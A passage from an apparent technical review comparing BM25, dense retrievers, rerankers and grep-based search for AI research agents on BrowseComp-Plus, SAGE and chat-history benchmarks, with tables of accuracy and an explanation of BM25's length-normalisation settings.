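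Agents find far more evidence when they write their own search queries. GPT-5 collected 61.7% of the evidence with BM25 over about 23 searches and 79.0% with the dense model. Each search returned five documents, cut to their first 512 tokens.

| Agent | Correct with BM25 (%) | Correct with dense (%) | Searches with BM25 | Searches with dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 | 23.2 | 21.7 |
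| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 | 25.9 | 24.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21.1 | 34.6 | 26.9 | 23.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 | 36.1 | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 10.4 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5 | 10.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Every agent was more accurate with the dense model than with BM25, and most also searched less. The dense model multiplied GPT-4.1's accuracy by 2.4 and GPT-5's by only 1.25, probably because GPT-5 searches more than twice as often as GPT-4.1 and can recover from a bad result. Qwen3-32B gained little in absolute terms because it rarely searched.

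Finding the documents is the main difficulty. When GPT-4.1 received all the evidence documents at once, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly.

The benchmark does not count abstentions, but each agent reports its confidence in its answer. The calibration error measures how far this confidence is from the agent's accuracy. For GPT-4.1 it was 69 points with BM25 and 55 with the dense model, so the agent was usually confident and wrong with either. For GPT-5 it was 13.5 with BM25 and 9.1 with the dense model. Better retrieval reduced the error for most agents, though o3's rose from 12.6 to 16.8. Of the documents GPT-5 cited, 72% were labelled evidence with BM25 and 83% with the dense model.

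### Long documents and BM25's settings

These results seemed to show that research agents need a strong dense retriever. Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026) reran the benchmark in *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* with two open models as agents, gpt-oss-20b and the 30-billion-parameter GLM-4.7-Flash. They also split the collection into 2.77 million passages of at most 250 words, each preceded by its document's title. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. RepLLaMA is a dense retriever built on the language model Llama 2.

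| Retriever | gpt-oss-20b, passages | gpt-oss-20b, documents | GLM-4.7-Flash, passages | GLM-4.7-Flash, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 57.2 | 25.9 | 44.5 | 19.6 |
| SPLADE-v3 | 51.6 | 47.6 | 46.6 | 44.8 |
| ColBERTv2 | 52.1 | 48.1 | 46.4 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 41.7 | 42.1 | 35.7 | 37.4 |
| RepLLaMA | 40.6 | 36.3 | 33.1 | 33.0 |

With gpt-oss-20b, BM25 was the worst retriever on whole documents but the best on passages, where it scored 15.5 points higher than the dense model that had beaten it in the original study. With GLM-4.7-Flash, SPLADE and ColBERT scored slightly higher than BM25 on passages, but both single-vector models scored well below it.

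A small part of BM25's gain with passages comes from their shorter length, which leaves more room in the model's context window. As a result, gpt-oss-20b finished 97% of the questions with BM25 passages and 81% with documents, and unfinished questions count as wrong. How BM25 handles long documents matters more.

The term *k*₁(1 − *b* + *b* × *l<sub>d</sub>*/*L*) in the denominator of BM25's formula grows with document length. Suppose a query word occurs three times in a document of 2,600 words, half the average length, and ten times in one of 26,000 words, five times the average. The word is three times as frequent in the short document, which is more likely to be about the subject. The table shows the word's contribution to each score as a multiple of its rarity weight.

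| Setting | Short document | Long document |
|---|---|---|
| *k*₁ = 0.9, *b* = 0.4 | 1.53 | 1.54 |
| *k*₁ = 3.8, *b* = 0.87 | 2.80 | 1.78 |
| *k*₁ = 10, *b* = 1 | 4.13 | 1.83 |

With the common setting of *k*₁ = 0.9 and *b* = 0.4, the long document scores slightly higher. With *b* = 1, a word's contribution to the score depends only on how often it occurs per thousand words. The larger *k*₁ also helps because long documents mention many words in passing. With it, a single mention in a document of average length scores only 1 point out of a possible 11, instead of 1 out of 1.9. Passages of at most 250 words have similar lengths and few repetitions, so the settings matter much less for them.

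Changing the settings, or indexing only the start of each document, brought BM25 close to its result on passages:

| BM25 on documents, gpt-oss-20b | Evidence found (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *k*₁ = 0.9, *b* = 0.4 | 36.6 | 25.9 |
| *k*₁ = 3.8, *b* = 0.87 | 60.1 | 44.3 |
| *k*₁ = 10, *b* = 1 | 64.7 | 50.6 |
| *k*₁ = 0.9, *b* = 0.4, first 512 tokens only | 64.2 | 51.3 |

Meng and colleagues chose the setting of 10 and 1 by testing many pairs on the benchmark's own questions, since it has no separate set for tuning. The resulting score is therefore somewhat inflated, and they advise caution in comparing it with the other retrievers. The setting of 3.8 and 0.87 comes from earlier work on MS MARCO documents, so it avoids this problem, and with it BM25 still scored two points above Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Indexing only the first 512 tokens needs no tuning either, but it suits this collection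 unusually well because, for 86.5% of the questions, the answer is in the first 512 tokens of at least one document.

An earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues fits this explanation. When they added about 9.7 million web pages to the collection, BM25's recall@5 on the original questions rose from 1.2% to 2.2%, while Qwen3-Embedding-8B's fell from 14.5% to 11.6%. They attribute BM25's gain to better estimates of how rare each word is. But the added pages are much shorter and lower the average document length from about 7,800 tokens to about 1,100. For the original documents, this has the same effect on the length term as raising *k*₁ to about 3.1 and *b* to about 0.83, close to the MS MARCO setting.

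### Better settings and longer result lists

Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, gave stronger agents a better-configured BM25, with *k*₁ set to 25 and *b* to 1. In their program, Pi-Serini, each search retrieves up to 1,000 documents, but the agent first receives excerpts from only five. The agent can then look further down the list or open a document.

In Pi-Serini, GPT-5 answered 74.6% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 83.1%. In the runs that Chen and colleagues had published, rescored by the same judge, GPT-5 reached 58.3% with BM25 and 73.0% with the dense model. The BM25 settings account for much of the improvement. In a test on 100 questions with GPT-5.4, raising k1 from 0.9 to 25 and b from 0.4 to 1 increased accuracy from 64% to 82%.

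This doesn't show that BM25 beats a dense retriever, because Hsu and colleagues never tested Pi-Serini with one. They also tuned the settings on a sample of the benchmark's questions, and they caution that BM25 is not always enough.

The longer lists helped less than the recall figures suggest. When GPT-5.4's searches returned 1,000 documents instead of five, the share of evidence somewhere in the lists rose from 70.5% to 95.8%, but the share in the excerpts that the agent looked at never exceeded 74.7%. Even when a document's excerpt is shown, the language model still has to recognise that the document matters.

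### Keyword queries and training questions

Agents tend to write queries the way people type into a web search box. For one question about a football match, gpt-oss-20b searched for `"90+7" attendance 61700`, and GLM-4.7-Flash for `"61,888" football match Stockholm Vienna Prague`. Rare numbers and names suit BM25, although standard BM25 software ignores the quotation marks. Most neural retrievers were trained on questions written as full sentences, such as those in MS MARCO.

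Meng and colleagues measured the effect of this mismatch by having gpt-oss-20b turn each query into a question before the search. One version of the rewriter received only the query, while the other also received the agent's latest reasoning. For the query `"61,880" football attendance`, the first version produced "What is the football attendance number 61,880?", which asks about the number. The second produced "What football match had an attendance of 61,880?", which is what the agent was searching for. The table gives accuracy on passages.

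| Retriever | Agent's query (%) | Rewritten from the query (%) | Rewritten with the reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 57.2 | 57.8 | 55.7 |
| SPLADE-v3 | 51.6 | 51.0 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 41.7 | 40.4 | 45.9 |

Rewriting the queries with the reasoning helped both neural retrievers by about four points and slightly hurt BM25. SPLADE then matched BM25, but Qwen3-Embedding-8B closed only about a quarter of its gap to BM25, so most of that gap has another cause. Qwen3 was trained on synthetic data that includes much longer texts, not on MS MARCO, and Meng and colleagues suspect that it handles short passages less well.

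Adding a reranker made a larger difference. When monoT5-3B, which was trained on MS MARCO, reordered BM25's first 50 passages, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy rose from 57.2% to 68.9% and its searches per question fell from 31.0 to 27.6. That accuracy is close to the 70.1% that GPT-5 reached with the dense model in the original study, although gpt-oss-20b has only 20 billion parameters.

The choice of first-stage retriever still mattered after reranking. With the same reranker, SPLADE reached 64.6% and Qwen3-Embedding-8B reached 55.9%, which is below BM25 without a reranker. Rank1, a reranker that writes out its reasoning, did no better than monoT5 on BM25's results (68.7%). In one case, an agent searched for "radiation" and "protein" as separate keywords, but Rank1 treated them as the name of a protein and marked an irrelevant passage as relevant.

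### Scientific papers

BM25 also did well in *SAGE* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,200 questions on computer science, natural science, health care and the humanities, with about 40,000 to 50,000 papers per field. Half of the questions describe one paper that the agent must identify, and the others ask for background literature on a research problem. The agent was DR Tulu, an open model trained for research tasks, which could run at most ten searches per question. The table gives the percentage of target papers identified and, for background literature, the share of relevant papers found, with the most relevant ones counting double.

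| Retriever | One paper, 5 results per search | One paper, 10 results | Background, 5 results | Background, 10 results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 75.8 | 81.2 | 25.5 | 30.7 |
| gte-Qwen2-7B | 46.9 | 63.0 | 26.0 | 33.0 |
| ReasonIR-8B | 38.7 | 49.3 | 17.3 | 26.2 |

Hu and colleagues attribute BM25's lead mainly to the agent's keyword queries, but also to the length of the papers, which average about 13,400 tokens that a dense retriever has to compress into one vector. ReasonIR, the retriever trained on difficult synthetic questions, also returned the same papers more often, supplying about two different papers per search compared with three for BM25. In one case the agent was looking for a paper that uses physics-informed heuristics, and ReasonIR returned papers with "physics-informed" in the title. The agent then emphasized that phrase more in its next queries and moved further from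 the right paper.

Keyword queries can't fully explain BM25's advantage. Hu and colleagues repeated the test with SearchR1-32B, an agent that writes its queries as ordinary sentences, and BM25 still identified 35.0% of the papers, compared with 17.5% for gte-Qwen2 and 12.9% for ReasonIR.

The wording of the questions probably helps BM25 as well. GPT-5-mini wrote them from details of the target paper, and a typical question gives the full titles of two works that the paper cites. BM25 can match those titles in the paper's reference list. When Hu and colleagues removed this part of the questions, DR Tulu's score fell by 24.6% with BM25 and by 16.0% with ReasonIR. BM25 and gte-Qwen2 were about equal on the background questions, which describe a research problem without such titles.

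Hu and colleagues also tried to make the papers easier to find. They put each paper's authors, venue, year and citation count at the start of its text, along with eight keywords from a language model. This raised BM25's score on the one-paper questions by 8.2 points and the dense retrievers' scores by less than two.

They offer several reasons why their results differ from those of BrowseComp-Plus. One is that agents on BrowseComp-Plus write queries in natural language, but the queries Meng and colleagues collected on that benchmark are mostly keywords. Another is that the dense model there encoded only the first 4,096 tokens of each document, where the answer often is, while BM25 searched the full text. BM25's unsuitable settings explain the difference at least as well.

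### A retriever trained on agents' reasoning

The rewriting experiment suggests that an agent's reasoning contains information that its query lacks. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AgentIR*, trained a dense retriever to use the reasoning directly, so the system needs no separate rewriting step. Their example is a question about an artist from a country that joined the European Union in 1995. After several searches, the agent wrote the query "backroom studio early 2010s euphoric". A conventional dense retriever treated this as a search for video game studios. In its reasoning before the query, the agent had stated that it wanted a composer, that the award in the question was a Grammy, and that the genre was probably progressive house. When the retriever was also given this reasoning, the search led to the Swedish producer Otto Knows.

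Ordinary question sets don't contain an agent's intermediate queries, so the researchers had to generate them:

1. The open agent Tongyi-DeepResearch worked through existing research questions, using Qwen3-Embedding-8B for its searches.
2. For each search, a language model that knew the final answer reordered the first 50 results, together with documents known to help with the question.
3. The top document became the positive example and the bottom seven became the negatives.
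4. The researchers kept only the runs that ended in a correct answer, which gave 5,238 training examples.

They used these examples to fine-tune Qwen3-Embedding-4B. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on BrowseComp-Plus with three agents.

| Retriever | Tongyi-DeepResearch | gpt-oss-120b | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 34.0 | 36.0 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 48.7 | 47.6 | 50.5 |
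| The same, with the reasoning added | 55.5 | 51.3 | 50.9 |
| The same, fine-tuned on queries alone | 59.4 | 59.2 | 57.5 |
| AgentIR-4B (fine-tuned with the reasoning) | 66.3 | 67.0 | 64.7 |

Fine-tuning helped all three agents, although the training queries came from only one of them. Adding the reasoning without fine-tuning helped less, and hardly at all with GLM-4.7. Including all the earlier reasoning in the search as well lowered Tongyi-DeepResearch's accuracy from 66.3% to 63.1%. The latest reasoning usually repeats what the agent has established without the wrong guesses that remain in the full history.

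The BM25 scores here are probably too low, because Chen and colleagues followed the benchmark's original procedure, in which BM25 searches whole documents. When Meng and colleagues used BM25 to search passages, the smaller gpt-oss-20b reached 57.2%, and 68.9% with a reranker. The second score is slightly higher than the one gpt-oss-120b reached with AgentIR. The two studies also used different software, and neither tested AgentIR on passages.

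### Keyword search without an index

Some agents use no retriever. Like the file-searching agent on the company documents, they look for exact strings, usually with grep, a command-line program that prints every line containing a given string or pattern. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 tools of this kind inside the coding program Claude Code. It answered 80.0% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly at a total cost of $1,016, compared with 69.0% and $1,440 when the same model used the dense retriever Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

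They also tested the small model GPT-5.4 nano on 100 questions:

| Search tool | Correct (%) | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 32 | $0.053 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 45 | $0.050 |
| Grep and file reading only | 61 | $0.036 |
| Full command line | 73 | $0.102 |

The agent with the full command line found 28% of the documents that contain the answer on average, against 57% with the dense retriever. Li and colleagues argue that the command-line agent made better use of what it found because it could search inside a document and read the lines around a match. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they counted 176 questions that only the grep agent answered correctly. On 59 of them, the agent with the dense retriever answered incorrectly even though it had found every document containing the answer.

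Some of the advantage may come from the test's design. In the benchmark's usual procedure, the agent with a retriever sees only the start of each document and can't open the rest, while the grep agent can read everything. In tests by Meng and colleagues, giving gpt-oss-20b a tool for opening full documents raised its accuracy with Qwen3-Embedding-8B from 42.1% to 45.5%. GPT-5.4 nano answered 73 questions correctly but reached a document with the answer on only 70, so at least three of its correct answers came from other documents, from memory or from text that wasn't logged.

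Li and colleagues report that their agents beat conventional retrievers on ranking tests too, but at least one baseline looks wrong. They report a BM25 score of 15.8 on SciFact, where Ren and colleagues had measured 66.5.

Searching without an index uses more resources as the collection grows, as it did on the company documents. When Li and colleagues doubled the BrowseComp-Plus collection to 200,000 documents, Claude's accuracy on 100 questions fell by 13.6 points and its tool calls rose from 39 to 87 per question. With 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%, and the agent used up its allowance on 20 questions.

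*Keyword search is all you need* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and colleagues, 2025) compared a keyword-searching agent with an ordinary RAG system using dense retrieval, on much smaller collections. Both used the older model Claude 3 Sonnet. Across five sets of documents, the agent's correctness score averaged 91% of the RAG system's. On the company filings of FinanceBench, the agent scored higher, at 30% or 33% (the text and the table give different averages) against 24%. The agent could search many times and the RAG system only once, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of keyword search.

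### How much depends on the agent program

The program that runs the agent can change which kind of search works better. In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) tested this on 116 questions about long chat histories, such as what preferences a user had mentioned months earlier. They ran five language models in their own program, Chronos, and in the command-line programs of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each search either put its results directly into the conversation or wrote them to a file that the agent had to open. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the ten combinations.

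| Model and program | Grep, direct | Grep, file | Vector, direct | Vector, file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Chronos | 93.1 | 80.2 | 83.6 | 81.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 76.7 | 68.1 | 75.0 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.4, Chronos | 89.7 | 87.1 | 81.9 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 93.1 | 55.2 | 75.9 | 67.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Chronos | 86.2 | 85.3 | 62.9 | 72.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini CLI | 87.1 | 68.1 | 67.2 | 74.1 |

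Grep beat vector search in all ten combinations when the results were returned directly, but vector search won five of the ten when the results went to a file. GPT-5.4 in Codex scored 38 points lower using grep with file output, although the search itself had not changed.

The grep results from Chronos are not a pure test of keyword search, because it starts every question by giving the agent 15 results from a vector search. Scores also vary a lot between runs. In a second experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored 94.0% with grep and the full chat history, apparently the same condition in which it had scored 76.7%. In Chronos, vector search beat grep for the same model this time, 92.2% to 89.7%. Sen and colleagues note that questions about chat histories often depend on an exact date or phrase, which favours grep, and that results could differ on other material.

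The software that serves the model also affects results. Meng and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b with Qwen3-Embedding-8B on the original BrowseComp-Plus documents and got 42.1%, against 34.6% in the original study. They attribute this 7.5-point difference, about half of BM25's original deficit with this agent, to a newer version of the serving software.

*Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026) found that the choice of search tool made little difference in code search. One language model searched software projects with an ordinary command line, with BM25, with a dense retriever, or with a program that chose between the last two for each query. The share of exactly correct results differed by about 0.04 between the four tools, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Changing the language model raised that share from 0.03 to 0.30 on a sample of 30 queries. The agent was limited by the model's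 choice among the candidate files, whichever tool had found them.
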